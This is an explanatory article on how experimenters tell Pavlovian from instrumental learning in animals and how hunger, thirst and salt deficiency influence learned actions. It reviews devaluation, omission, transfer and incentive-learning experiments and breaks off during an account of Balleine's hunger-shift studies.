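# Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning, and How Hunger, Thirst and Other Primary Motivational States Influence Action

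## Pavlovian and instrumental learning, and how experimenters tell them apart

Pavlovian and instrumental learning are the two forms of associative learning that psychologists have studied most in animals. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, and the relation between the events does not depend on what the animal does. In a familiar example, Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food. In instrumental learning, also called operant learning, an animal learns from the relation between its own action and the consequence, as when a rat presses a lever and gets a pellet. Most situations in which an animal finds food contain both relations, so experimenters have had to invent ways to separate them.

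Hunger, thirst and a lack of salt all change what an animal does, but they do not change all of its learned behaviour at the same time or by the same amount. Most explanations of these differences start from the distinction between Pavlovian and instrumental learning. A single piece of laboratory apparatus is enough to introduce the terms.

### One chamber, two contingencies

An experiment might place a hungry rat in a small chamber with a loudspeaker that can sound a tone and a lever that sticks out of the front wall. Beside the lever is the magazine, the recess where food pellets arrive. In some chambers, the rat has to push a hinged flap covering the magazine to eat. The pellet is the outcome, a term that covers any food, fluid, shock or other significant event that a cue predicts or an action produces.

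To arrange a Pavlovian contingency, the experimenter could withdraw the lever, sound the tone for ten seconds, and then drop a pellet regardless of what the rat does, repeating this many times a day. After some days the rat goes to the magazine when it hears the tone, and the tone is then a cue (the literature calls it a conditioned stimulus). To arrange an instrumental contingency, the experimenter could keep the speaker silent, return the lever, and drop a pellet only when the rat presses it.

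The contingency describes how the apparatus works, so it does not establish what the rat has learned. A rat that presses a lever for pellets also sees the lever shortly before it eats, so the lever predicts food much as the tone did. Similarly, a rat that waits for the tone still has to push the flap to get the pellet. Some writers treat overshadowing and blocking, in which one cue reduces learning about another, as signs of Pavlovian learning, but others dispute this.

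An observer also cannot tell from the kind of movement whether a response is Pavlovian or instrumental. B. F. Skinner, who founded the study of operant behaviour, thought that Pavlovian learning mainly concerned glands and smooth muscle. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) traces how long that opinion lasted and explains why it was wrong. The challenge to it began with the pigeon's peck at an illuminated key, which Skinner's followers had used for years as a model operant response. Brown and Jenkins lit the key and then gave the bird grain without requiring a peck, a procedure that became known as autoshaping. Of their 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key within 160 trials, and most of them made their first peck between trials 20 and 40. Pigeons that got the light and the grain unpaired, or in the reverse order, did not reliably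 start to peck. A pigeon that pecks a key may therefore be working for food or reacting to a signal for it.

### Three links, and what happens when the food loses its worth

Psychologists describe what an animal learns as links. In a stimulus-stimulus link, one stimulus activates the representation of another. The tone makes the rat think of the pellet, so the rat behaves towards the tone partly as it would towards food. In a stimulus-action link, a stimulus triggers an action without any representation of its outcome. The rat presses the lever when it sees it, without thinking of the pellet. Habits are based on links of this second kind. Edward Thorndike, who studied animal learning at the start of the twentieth century, held that a reward strengthens the link between the situation and whatever movement came just before the reward, but is not itself part of what the animal learns.

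An action-outcome link is knowledge that an action produces a particular outcome, such as that pressing a lever yields pellets. This knowledge does not produce action by itself. Edwin Guthrie complained that a rat with only such knowledge would be "buried in thought", and Delamater (2011), in *At the Interface of Learning and Cognition*, reviews two answers. Pavlov proposed that the link also runs backwards, so that the thought of the outcome activates the action that used to produce it. Mackintosh and Dickinson proposed instead that the rat combines a belief that pressing yields pellets with a desire for pellets, and infers that it should press. The desire corresponds to incentive value, the worth an animal assigns to an outcome when it decides whether to act for it. Behaviour that rests on both an action-outcome link and incentive value is goal-directed.

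Stimulus-stimulus links correspond only approximately to Pavlovian learning, and stimulus-action links to instrumental learning. Instrumental behaviour can be habitual or goal-directed, even when the same rat is pressing the same lever. Pavlovian responses vary too. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* describes a direct pathway from sensation to movement in the sea hare *Aplysia*, a marine mollusc that withdraws its gill at a light touch after the touch has repeatedly accompanied a strong stimulus to the tail. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes a third possibility, in which a rat that pokes its nose into the food port at a tone may have linked the tone to the general goodness of food, with no detail of taste or texture.

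To find out which link is at work, experimenters change the outcome's value after training. This is called revaluation, or devaluation when the value falls. They can make the animal ill after it eats the food, let it eat the food until it has had enough, or change how hungry or thirsty it is. They do this without the lever or the tone present, so that the animal learns nothing new about either. Then they bring back the lever or the tone and watch how the animal responds.

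| Link | What the rat has learned | After the pellets lose their worth |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-stimulus | The tone goes with pellets | The rat visits the magazine less when the tone sounds |
| Stimulus-action | At the sight of the lever, press | The rat presses as before |
| Action-outcome | Pressing yields pellets | The rat presses less, provided that their incentive value for it has fallen |

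Experimenters must run the test in extinction, meaning that no outcome is delivered, so that the animal's behaviour can depend only on what it learned earlier. If the dispenser kept working, a rat pressing purely out of habit would get a pellet that now disgusts it, and the bad pellet would directly weaken the link between stimulus and action. Within minutes its pressing would fall like that of a goal-directed rat, and experimenters could not tell the two apart.

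Results in extinction can differ greatly from results when the action earns its usual outcome. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose solution. They then made half the rats ill at once and the other half ill six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. In a 30-minute extinction test the next day, the two groups performed the first action about equally often. When the sequence later earned sucrose again, both groups began at similar rates, but the rats that had been put off sucrose quickly cut back on both actions. If the experimenters had tested the rats only with sucrose available, they would not have seen that devaluing it initially left the first action unchanged. Extinction also slows every rat's responding, so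 the experimenter needs a control group, or a second action in the same animal, for comparison.

### What the devaluation tests found

Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla ran the test on a Pavlovian response in 1975. They paired a tone with food until their rats became more active whenever the tone sounded. Then, without sounding the tone, they devalued the food by following it with rapid rotation, which rats dislike. When the tone sounded again, without food, these rats were less active than rats whose food had not been devalued. The tone had never accompanied the rotation, so if it had simply triggered activity, devaluing the food should not have reduced that activity. The tone must have activated some representation of the food, through which the devaluation reduced the response.

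An experiment by Kerfoot and colleagues (2007), which Delamater describes, shows how detailed the representation can be. They paired a tone with liquid sucrose and then, for some rats, paired sucrose with an injection of lithium chloride, a salt that makes rats ill. In the test, they played the tone while the rats drank plain water, and filmed how the rats licked. Rats that had learned about the tone and still liked sucrose licked with the movements rats make for something sweet. Rats that had learned to associate sucrose with illness made few of those movements and more movements of disgust than any other group. Since both groups were drinking water, the tone apparently made it taste, or seem to taste, of sucrose.

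This strong effect fades with longer training. Holland and colleagues found that the tone changed how rats licked at water much less after 112 pairings with sucrose than after 16. Yet devaluing the sucrose still reduced magazine visits during the tone as much as it had after short training. Delamater suggests that the tone first evokes an image of sucrose that the rat confuses with real sucrose, and later an expectancy that sucrose is due in the magazine, though he admits that the reasons for the change are speculative. The magazine result matters more for using devaluation as a test, because it means that long Pavlovian training need not turn a response into a reflex.

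Recent work with mice is consistent with this. In *Reward Devaluation Attenuates Cue-Evoked Sucrose Seeking*, the experimenters paired a clicking sound with sucrose solution over 12 sessions, gave some of the mice unlimited sucrose in their home cages for several days, and then tested all of them in extinction. The sound had less effect on magazine entries in the mice given unlimited sucrose. But Pavlovian responses do not always change with the value of the outcome. *Habits in Pavlovian learning* reports that, after long exposure, preferences for a flavour that had been paired with a palatable taste resisted devaluation by satiety.

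The classic test for actions comes from *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981). Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and also received another food free. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other an aversion to the free food. In extinction, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the other group.

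The comparison with free food makes the experiment persuasive. Both groups had been ill after eating, and both had an aversion to something they had eaten in the apparatus, so illness or a general distaste for the place could hardly explain the difference. In the first of the two experiments, the foods came on separate days. In the second, they strictly alternated within each session, so the rats could not have associated a particular session with a particular food. The experimenters also checked that the two aversions were equally strong by letting the rats earn the foods again. Thorndike's account cannot explain the result, because it holds that the rat never learns what pressing the lever produces.

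Colwill and Rescorla (1985) improved the test by comparing two actions in the same rat. As Delamater describes it, their rats learned the actions in separate sessions, and each action earned a different outcome. Then, with neither action available, the experimenters gave the rats one outcome followed by lithium chloride and, on another day, the other outcome without it. In a final extinction test, the rats could choose between the two actions, and they preferred the one whose outcome had kept its value. A rat that was only less hungry, or generally wary, would have cut back on both actions equally.

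Instrumental actions can still be habits. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that whether lever pressing becomes habitual can depend on the schedule of reward. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so a rat that presses faster eats more. On an interval schedule, a press earns food only after some time has passed, so pressing faster gains little. Both groups would have looked the same to an observer before the test, but devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats and had much less effect on the interval-trained rats.

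Devaluation can show whether behaviour depends on a representation of the outcome, but not whether the animal has connected that outcome with a cue or with its own action. A lever that has regularly come before sucrose is itself a cue for sucrose, so a rat might press it less after devaluation because the lever attracts it less. To tell these possibilities apart, experimenters have to manipulate the contingency.

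### Making the response cost the reward

The most direct interference is an omission schedule, in which the response cancels the outcome. The light still precedes grain, but only if the bird doesn't peck the key. A bird that pecks to get grain should stop, whereas one that pecks because the light predicts grain may continue even though it loses food by doing so. Sheffield had used the method with dogs, and one, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials in which salivation cancelled her food.

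Williams and Williams extended the schedule to pigeons in 1969. As Lewon and Domjan describe it, a key lit up for six seconds and grain followed, but pecking the lit key cancelled the grain for that trial. For ten pigeons this rule applied from the first pairing, so no peck at the lit key had ever been followed by grain. All ten still began to peck, and nine persisted. Other birds had first received grain for pecking. When pecking began to cancel the grain instead, their rate dropped slightly, and they kept pecking over more than 1,000 trials.

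The ten birds that started under the omission rule are more important evidence than the birds with a history of grain for pecking, which might have been repeating an old habit. The ten birds' pecking varied a good deal, but on a Pavlovian account one would expect pecking to fluctuate at an intermediate level. Each peck produces a light without grain, which weakens the light as a predictor of grain. When a bird pecks less, it sees more pairings of light and grain, and the light becomes a stronger predictor again.

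It is still unclear how strong the effect is. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, point out that Sanabria and colleagues later saw much less of this self-defeating pecking. The procedures differed, since a peck put the light out in the original experiment, while in the later one the light stayed on for a fixed time whatever the bird did. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds may also have differed, with some drawn to the signal and others to the place where food arrives. Their computer model, which assumes this, reproduces both sets of results, but they set its parameters by hand to fit the general pattern, so the explanation is only a possibility. They also note that pigeons that could not stop pecking would shift their pecks to another lit key where pecking did no harm, which shows that consequences influenced where the birds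 pecked even when they did not stop the pecking.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, went further and made the food move away as the animal approached. He taught 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, to eat from a cup, then placed them one at a time in a straight alley with the cup some way off. Photocells tracked the chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did. If the chick walked 10 cm towards the cup, the cup moved 20 cm away, leaving the chick 10 cm further from it. To eat, the chick had to walk away from the cup and let it catch up. For the other 20, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so walking towards it still worked but took longer. In each group, half the chicks saw only the cup move, and half saw everything around them move with it.

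The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute for each trial. When the whole scene moved, chicks that had to walk away from the food reached it on 22% of trials, against 94% for chicks that could approach it. When only the cup moved, the figures were 35% and 99%. At the end, Hershberger turned the motor off, and the chicks that had failed so often now succeeded on nearly every trial, so an inability to walk or a lack of interest in food could not explain their earlier failures.

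Five of the chicks that saw the whole scene move never advanced beyond the nearest starting point, 7.6 cm from the cup, and as a group averaged less than one success a day per chick. Chick number 3, in the same group, did very well. It learned to sidestep along the alley with its head up, looking at a piece of glitter tape on the wall above the cup, and to lower its head to eat only when it was level with the tape. If it looked down too soon, it chased the cup away like the others. When only the cup moved, the chicks at first learned to go to the tape, which marked the right spot on the wall, but then got worse because they started turning towards the cup before they reached it.

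Hershberger was testing William Powers's theory that animals act to bring what they perceive into line with what they intend to perceive, and he did not interpret the chicks' behavior as Pavlovian learning. On Powers's theory, doubling the cup's movement turns a self-correcting loop into a runaway one. Lesaint and colleagues cite the chicks among the cases that others have attributed to conflict between Pavlovian and instrumental control. The two interpretations are compatible, since one concerns how an approach unfolds and the other what triggers it. But the chicks are weaker evidence for Pavlovian control than the pigeons are. Every chick had eaten from the cup, and there was no comparison group for which the cup had never been paired with food, so the experiment cannot show that a learned prediction drove the approach. It does show that approaching food can be very hard to unlearn, even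 when approaching causes the animal to lose the food.

### Needs, values and the transfer experiment

So far the rat has been hungry. Hunger, like thirst, salt deficiency and nausea, is a primary motivational state, a bodily state that is not itself learned. Incentive value, by contrast, is a learned preference for a particular outcome, and it can lag behind changes in the body's state. A rat that has always eaten these pellets when hungry may not have learned what they are worth to it when it is full. Balleine and colleagues use the term incentive learning for the process by which an animal acquires or revises an outcome's incentive value by consuming it in a given motivational state.

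Incentive salience is the pull of a cue or outcome on attention and approach. Researchers who use the term also call it "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from wanting in the ordinary sense. A fair example is the pigeon that is drawn to peck the lit key even though pecking loses it the grain.

Cues can also affect actions other than approaching the cue. Pavlovian-instrumental transfer is the effect of a separately trained cue on the rate or choice of an instrumental action, and an experiment to measure it has three stages. In one stage, the animal learns to press a lever for food, with no cue. In another, the experimenter removes the lever and pairs a tone with food. In the last, the experimenter returns the lever and plays the tone from time to time, but gives no food. Since the animal has never pressed the lever during the tone before this stage, it cannot have formed a habit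 of pressing when the tone sounds. If it now presses faster during the tone than in silence, the tone must affect pressing by some means other than such a habit.

In *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice*, mice first had instrumental training, then eight days of Pavlovian sessions with the levers retracted. White noise was paired with grain pellets and a tone with chocolate pellets. Each sound lasted two minutes and played four times in an hour, while detectors counted how often the mouse put its head into the food magazine. Experimenters use these counts to confirm that an animal has learned about the cues before testing how the cues affect its lever pressing.

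Transfer can be specific or general, and an experiment by Corbit and Balleine (2005), also described by Delamater, showed both. Rats learned two actions that each earned a different food. They then learned three cues, one for each of those foods and one for a third food that no action had earned. A cue for one of the earned foods increased only the action that had produced that food, which is specific transfer. The cue for the third food increased both actions, which is general transfer. Damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala removed the general effect and spared the specific one, and damage to the basolateral part did the reverse. So a single cue can bring a particular food to mind and also motivate the animal to work for any food, and the brain seems to handle these two effects separately.

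Suppose an experimenter trains a hungry rat in this way, feeds it until it is full, and returns it to the chamber with the dispenser empty. The rat is no longer hungry, but it has learned nothing new about the tone, the lever or the pellets. The change in hunger could affect pressing in two ways. If the tone motivates the rat less as hunger fades, pressing may fall without the rat tasting another pellet. If pressing depends on the value the rat gave the pellets when it was hungry, it may keep pressing until it has eaten some while full. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments in which pushing the magazine flap changed directly with the animal's bodily state, while lever pressing changed only after the animal had eaten the food in its new state.

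## The view that need energises action through Pavlovian cues

The oldest explanation of how need affects action makes no distinction between a flap and a lever. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, proposed in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) that all bodily needs contribute to a single quantity, drive, and that drive strengthens whatever the animal is already disposed to do. In its simplest form, his rule is a product:

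tendency to respond = habit strength × drive

Habit strength is specific to one stimulus-action link and grows with reward, while drive applies to all of the animal's habits. The tendency to perform an action is its habit strength multiplied by drive. Suppose a rat's habit strength is 0.6 for pressing the lever and 0.2 for rearing against the wall. At a drive of 1, the tendencies are 0.6 and 0.2. If the experimenter withholds food for longer and drive rises to 2, they become 1.2 and 0.4. The rat does more of both, and the difference between the two tendencies doubles. At a drive of zero it does neither, however well it has learned them.

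On this theory, a change in hunger should alter lever pressing immediately, even if the rat has not tasted the food since the change. Experiments that shift rats between hunger and satiety have contradicted this prediction. The theory also implies that one need can substitute for another, because hunger and thirst both add to the same drive. Hull did propose that needs could also direct behaviour, because each produces its own internal sensations, such as a dry mouth. A rat can learn to link a sensation to an action, but only while it has that sensation.

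### Moving the motivation into the cue

Hull and his colleague Kenneth Spence later added a second source of motivation, the expected reward. They traced it to small Pavlovian responses, such as licking and salivating, that the surroundings elicit before the food arrives. In 1967, Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon set out the best-known version of two-process theory, which kept the idea that Pavlovian learning motivates instrumental action but dropped the requirement that it work through visible responses.

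Gilroy, Everett and Delamater (2014) summarise this view in *Response-Outcome versus Outcome-Response Associations in Pavlovian-to-Instrumental Transfer*. A cue that has come before food activates a general motivational state in the brain, which Rescorla and Solomon called a central state. Lever pressing for food depends on the same appetitive state, so the cue makes the rat press faster. A cue for shock activates an aversive state, which opposes the appetitive one, so the rat presses more slowly for food.

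The theory also covers actions that avoid something unpleasant. A cue for shock should speed up such an action, because the cue and the action both depend on the aversive state. Rescorla and LoLordo had already found in 1965 that dogs trained to jump a barrier to avoid shock jumped more often during a signal for shock and less often during a signal that no shock was coming. The same cue can therefore speed up one action and slow down another, which a single drive that multiplies every habit cannot explain.

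On this view, hunger and thirst motivate action through learned cues, rather than through bodily need alone. The chamber, the lever and any tone have all become cues for food, and they excite the rat. If a cue's power to excite depends on whether the animal currently needs the outcome, then a change in need can immediately alter how fast the rat presses, even if it does not know what the lever produces.

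### Pressing for salt after a change of need

The strongest evidence for this view comes from an experiment on rats that lacked salt, published by E. E. Krieckhaus and George Wolf in 1968. *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes its design. Six groups of thirsty rats learned to press a lever for a fluid. Three groups earned solutions of different sodium salts, one earned potassium chloride, one earned calcium chloride, and one earned plain water. None of the rats was short of sodium at this stage, so the fluids mainly served to relieve their thirst.

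The experimenters then depleted all six groups of sodium, gave them as much water as they wanted, and tested them in extinction. The rats that had earned a sodium salt pressed two to three times as much as the others, whichever sodium salt it was. Psychologists call this the irrelevant-incentive effect, because the sodium was irrelevant to the rats' need during training.

Hull's drive does not explain the result, because all six groups had the same deficiency and drive should have multiplied their pressing by the same amount. Nor could the rats have linked the sensation of salt deficiency to the lever, since they had never pressed it while deficient before the test. Krieckhaus and Wolf also tested two groups without depleting them, one trained with sodium chloride and one with water. Neither pressed more than the depleted rats that had never earned sodium. Pressing rose only in rats that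 had encountered sodium in the chamber and were deficient in it when tested.

The connection between sodium deficiency and the taste of salt is probably innate, because a rat that has never lacked salt can hardly have learned that salt relieves the deficiency. Spector describes an earlier experiment by Handal that supports this. Sodium-depleted rats, given a salt solution for the first time, licked it vigorously within seconds of tasting it, even at a concentration that rats normally avoid. They also licked sodium bicarbonate, but almost ignored potassium chloride and calcium chloride. Their laboratory food contained some salt, so the taste may not have been entirely new to them, but they had never had the chance to learn that it relieved a deficiency.

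Quartermain, Miller and Wolf had also shown in 1967 that rats will work for salt as soon as they lack it. Their rats learned to press a lever for water, and the same lever then produced salt solution. Salt-depleted rats pressed at very high rates, and the more depleted they were, the more they pressed. They were pressing more than control rats within ten minutes, long before they could have drunk enough to correct the deficiency. However, these rats tasted salt during the test. The rats in the 1968 experiment did not, so whatever raised their pressing must have come from memory.

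### Free salt and earned salt

Spector concludes that the rats appeared to remember how they had obtained sodium, which would require an action-outcome link. But they might have learned something simpler, only that salt is available in this chamber. Once they needed salt, the chamber would excite them, and they would press the lever more because that was what they had learned to do there.

Dickinson and Nicholas recognised in 1983 that giving rats salt regardless of what they did could separate these possibilities, and Dickinson returned to the question in 1986. Some thirsty rats earned a sodium solution by pressing a lever. Others pressed for a different fluid and received the sodium solution whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then made the rats deficient in sodium and tested their pressing in extinction.

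If the rats were using an action-outcome link, only those that had earned salt should press more, because the others had learned that the lever produced something else. On the Pavlovian account, both groups should press more, because the chamber had predicted salt equally well for both. In the experiment, free salt raised later pressing as much as earned salt did. Earning salt by pressing had no detectable extra effect, so the surroundings, acting as a Pavlovian cue, are the more likely cause.

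The rats could have wrongly credited the lever with free deliveries that happened to arrive just after a press, but such coincidences should have produced a weaker effect than salt that the lever did produce. An experiment can also find no difference because it is not sensitive enough. However, Adams and Dickinson compared earned with free food in much the same way in 1981 and did find a difference. Experiments of this kind can therefore detect knowledge of what the lever produces, at least when the experimenter changes the outcome's value through illness.

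Dickinson and Nicholas found a second difference between the effects of sodium appetite and illness-induced aversion. They trained thirsty rats with either sodium or potassium solution, on a ratio or an interval schedule, and then gave them a sodium appetite. The rats trained with sodium pressed more than those trained with potassium, and the schedule did not affect the size of the difference. The effect of an aversion shrinks after interval training, so the sodium effect should have shrunk too if it relied on the same knowledge.

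They also found that the advantage was present when they tested the rats one day after training, but gone when they waited eight days. This result is harder to explain, because nothing in two-process theory predicts that surroundings will lose their power to excite within a week. Perhaps the rats forgot which fluid they had met in the chamber, though the experiment does not establish this.

If surroundings work as a cue for salt, they should affect behaviour even when there is no lever to press. *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* reports three experiments that support this. On alternate days, rats were confined in one compartment with salt solution to drink and in another with water. When they could later move between the two, with nothing to drink in either, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. When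 the experimenters reversed which rats lacked sodium, the preferences reversed. Because the rats had been shut in during training, they had not learned to get salt by walking into a compartment. They had instead learned which drink went with each compartment, and their current need determined which compartment attracted them.

### Hunger, thirst and the relevance of a cue

Salt appetite may be a special case, because rats seem to innately recognise sodium as what they lack. Dickinson and Dawson therefore studied hunger and thirst in two 1987 papers. They used sucrose solution, which can relieve both, and dry food pellets, which can relieve only hunger.

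In one paper, hungry rats learned that one cue predicted sucrose solution and another predicted pellets. When the rats were later made thirsty, they pressed a lever more during the sucrose cue than during the pellet cue, even though pressing produced nothing. Both cues had predicted something worth having when the rats were hungry, so the difference had to come from the new need. In the other paper, the same shift from hunger to thirst did not make rats favour an action that had earned sucrose. Thirst could immediately alter the effect of a cue, but it did not seem to alter the value that rats placed on what their actions produced.

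The cue result showed only that the rats pressed more during the sucrose cue than during the pellet cue. The sucrose cue might have increased pressing, or the pellet cue might have reduced it. *Asymmetrical Interactions Between Thirst and Hunger in Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer* (Balleine, 1994) showed that the pellet cue reduced pressing in thirsty rats, so the second explanation was at least partly right.

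Rescorla and Solomon's general appetitive state does not predict this, since a cue for food should activate that state and speed up pressing. The result makes more sense if the cue's effect depends on how useful the specific outcome it signals would be to the animal now. A thirsty rat has little use for dry food, and Verplanck and Hayes (1953), in *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, cite several earlier studies in which animals deprived of water ate less than usual.

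Balleine then reversed the needs. He trained thirsty rats with cues for sucrose and for saline, and tested them when they were hungry. The sucrose cue increased pressing, but the saline cue, which signalled a drink that does not relieve hunger, had no effect. By contrast, a cue for dry food had reduced pressing in thirsty rats. A theory that treats hunger and thirst as interchangeable contributions to one drive does not account for this asymmetry.

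These results changed the theory. A later review, *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, keeps Rescorla and Solomon's idea that cues motivate action, but holds that a cue's effect depends on whether the outcome it predicts is relevant to the animal's current state. It also holds that the animal need not have experienced the outcome in that state before. The review describes a second process, based on knowledge of what an action produces, which does require that experience.

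Work on the brain gives some reason to think that cues excite action through a process separate from the one that registers how much better food is when an animal is hungry. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011), in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, gave rats flupenthixol, a drug that blocks receptors for the chemical messenger dopamine. A cue for reward then no longer made the rats approach the place where the reward arrived, or speed up their instrumental responding. But sucrose still became more palatable to them when they were hungrier.

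### Choosing between two actions

The two-process view explains how a need can affect pressing before the animal has tasted the outcome in its new state, and why free salt has as much effect as earned salt. It explains choice between actions much less well. If a rat can press a left lever for pellets and a right lever for sucrose in the same chamber, the chamber predicts both foods, so any excitement it produces should speed up both actions. Yet in Colwill and Rescorla's 1985 experiment, rats with an aversion to one outcome mainly reduced the action that had produced it.

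Specific transfer raises the same difficulty. If a light has predicted pellets and a tone has predicted sucrose, each cue speeds up only the action that earns the same food. Gilroy and colleagues call this a serious problem for Rescorla and Solomon's view, under which both cues should activate the same appetitive state and so increase both actions.

To fix this problem, Trapold and Overmier suggested in 1972 that the light also brings to mind the sensory details of the pellets, such as their taste, and that this expectation is itself a stimulus that can trigger an action. On their account, the chamber had already made the rat expect pellets while it was learning to press the left lever, so it linked that expectation to pressing left. When the light later evokes the same expectation, the rat presses left, and it still does not need to know what the lever produces.

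Gilroy and colleagues tested the proposal with 32 hungry rats. One group learned to press each lever in its own distinctive chamber, so each chamber was paired with only one food. The other group learned both levers in both chambers. In a third chamber, all the rats then learned that a light signalled one food and a tone the other. The experimenters measured how strongly each cue steered the rats towards the lever that had produced the same food. If Trapold and Overmier were right, this effect should have been stronger in the first group, because those rats had pressed each lever while expecting only one food. If the rats had instead learned what each lever produced, the effect should have been weaker in the first group, because those rats could already predict the food from the chamber and so had less to learn about the lever.

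The cues influenced the second group's choices more strongly. This favours the idea that the rats had learned which food each lever produced, and that the link also worked in reverse, from the food to the lever, as Pavlov proposed. But even if these links explain which lever the rat chooses, they do not explain how need affects the choice. The light could make a rat think of pellets, and that thought could make it press the left lever, even if it had no appetite for pellets. Feeding rats beforehand does not always weaken this kind of transfer.

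Need can nevertheless affect choice directly in some circumstances. Dickinson's group trained thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain in the same sessions, one for sucrose solution and the other for saline. In a later test where neither action earned fluid, the rats favoured the action that had earned sucrose when they were hungry, but not when they were thirsty. All the rats had received both fluids in the same chamber, so general excitement from the surroundings could not have produced the preference. The experimenters attributed the difference between this result and the hunger-to-thirst result to the unequal effects of food and water deprivation. A rat without water also eats less, so these rats may already have been somewhat hungry when they learned the value of sucrose.

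## The view that actions wait for learned incentive value

If the rats that Dickinson's group trained while thirsty were also somewhat hungry, they could have learned during training how much sucrose was worth to them when hungry. That would explain why, when later tested hungry, they favoured the action that had earned sucrose. This explanation is part of a theory that Dickinson and Bernard Balleine developed at Cambridge, according to which cues can motivate action, but hunger cannot by itself raise the value a rat places on an outcome such as food pellets. The rat has to eat the pellets while hungry to learn that they are worth more then.

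Edward Tolman, who had long argued that rats act on expectations, made a similar claim in 1949. Later theorists generally agreed that an animal acts on what it knows and what it values. But Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, point out that these theories usually left out how the animal arrives at the value, which incentive learning was meant to explain.

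On this theory, a need affects value in two ways. Hunger makes food more rewarding when a rat eats it, so the rat learns to value the food highly. Later, the sensation of hunger brings back that high value. A rat that has eaten the same pellets both hungry and full can therefore value them highly when hungry but not when full. A rat that has eaten them only when hungry has a single, high value for them and will act on it even when full.

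### Illness after one session of pressing

In Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiment, the rats ate the pellets and became ill several times, so from the second time on they were tasting a food that had already made them ill. Their pressing might have fallen because of the illness itself, or because they had since discovered that the food now tasted bad. Balleine and Dickinson separated these possibilities in 1991 by making their rats ill only once.

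Balleine and colleagues compare two explanations of why a rat made ill after drinking sucrose might press less for it. The first is that sucrose may become a signal for illness. If so, a rat that knows that pressing yields sucrose, and that illness follows sucrose, already has reason to stop pressing. The second, from John Garcia's work on taste aversion, is that the illness leaves the rat with an aversion that it does not discover until it next drinks sucrose and finds it unpleasant. Only then can it lower the value it places on sucrose, and so press less.

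In a single session, the experimenters let thirsty rats press a lever for a sucrose solution that was new to them. They then injected the rats with lithium chloride, either immediately or after a delay long enough to prevent an aversion. Away from the lever, some of the rats in each condition then drank sucrose and the others drank water. Finally, all the rats could press the lever in extinction. The experimenters also recorded how often the rats pushed a panel over the magazine.

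| Illness after the session | Drink before the test | Lever pressing in extinction | Pushing the magazine panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Sucrose | Reduced | Reduced |
| Immediate | Water | Not reduced | Reduced |
| Delayed | Sucrose | Not reduced | Not reduced |
| Delayed | Water | Not reduced | Not reduced |

Pressing fell only in rats that had an aversion to the sucrose and had tasted it since acquiring the aversion. Immediate illness did not reduce pressing in rats that afterwards drank only water, and drinking sucrose again did not reduce it in rats without an aversion. The rats given water must have had the aversion, because they stopped pressing once the lever produced sucrose again and they tasted it.

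This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that sucrose had simply become a signal for illness. The rats had learned that the lever produced sucrose and had become ill after drinking it, but they did not infer from these facts that they should press less. Balleine and Dickinson obtained the same result in further experiments, although Rescorla later found, in chambers with no panel over the magazine, that a single illness could reduce an action before the animals tasted the outcome again.

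### Why panel pushing fell first

The rats that drank only water before the test pushed the panel less but pressed the lever as before. Their aversion was therefore strong enough to affect their behaviour, so a weak aversion cannot explain why they kept pressing. But the theory has trouble explaining why they pushed the panel less. Rats have to push the panel as well as press the lever to get sucrose, so if they still valued sucrose as highly as before, they should have kept pushing the panel too.

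Balleine and Dickinson concluded that pushing the panel was under Pavlovian control. During training, the rat had regularly seen the magazine just before getting sucrose, so the magazine attracted it as a cue for sucrose. They proposed that Pavlovian contingencies allow a primary motivational state to affect behaviour directly. Lever pressing depended instead on an action-outcome link and the incentive value of sucrose, and that value had not yet changed.

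Even the direct route to pushing or avoiding the panel depends on learning. The rat must have learned that sucrose arrives in the magazine and, in this experiment, must also have learned to associate sucrose with illness. It does not also need to drink the sucrose and learn that it is now worth less.

The difference between the lever and the panel does not prove that panel pushing is Pavlovian, because the panel is also closer to the sucrose. In later experiments with two actions in sequence, the action nearer to the outcome was more sensitive to a change in the outcome's value. Better evidence comes from a task in which the animal does not have to work for food. *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999) describes experiments by Perks and Clifton in which rats learned to associate one place with food and another with fluid. The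 rats preferred whichever place suited their current hunger or thirst, even if they had never consumed the food or fluid in that state. Making rats ill after sucrose also reduced their preference for a place associated with it, even though they had not tasted it again. These preferences probably depend on Pavlovian learning, because a place can predict sucrose without the rat having done anything to produce it.

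### Shifting hunger up and down

Taste aversions are themselves learned, so illness is not an ideal test of how needs affect action. In experiments published in 1992, Balleine used hunger instead. In one, well-fed rats learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. He then made some of them hungry and tested them in extinction. Hunger significantly increased pressing only in rats that had already eaten the new food while hungry. In the others, it had no detectable effect, contrary to Hull's prediction.

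Balleine also gave half of a group of rats food pellets when they were not hungry, then trained all the rats to press for pellets while hungry. After training, he fed half the rats in each condition freely and kept the rest hungry. The full rats that had never eaten the pellets when full pressed as much as the hungry rats, but those with that experience pressed less than any other group. He found the same pattern with a solution of maltodextrin, a carbohydrate.

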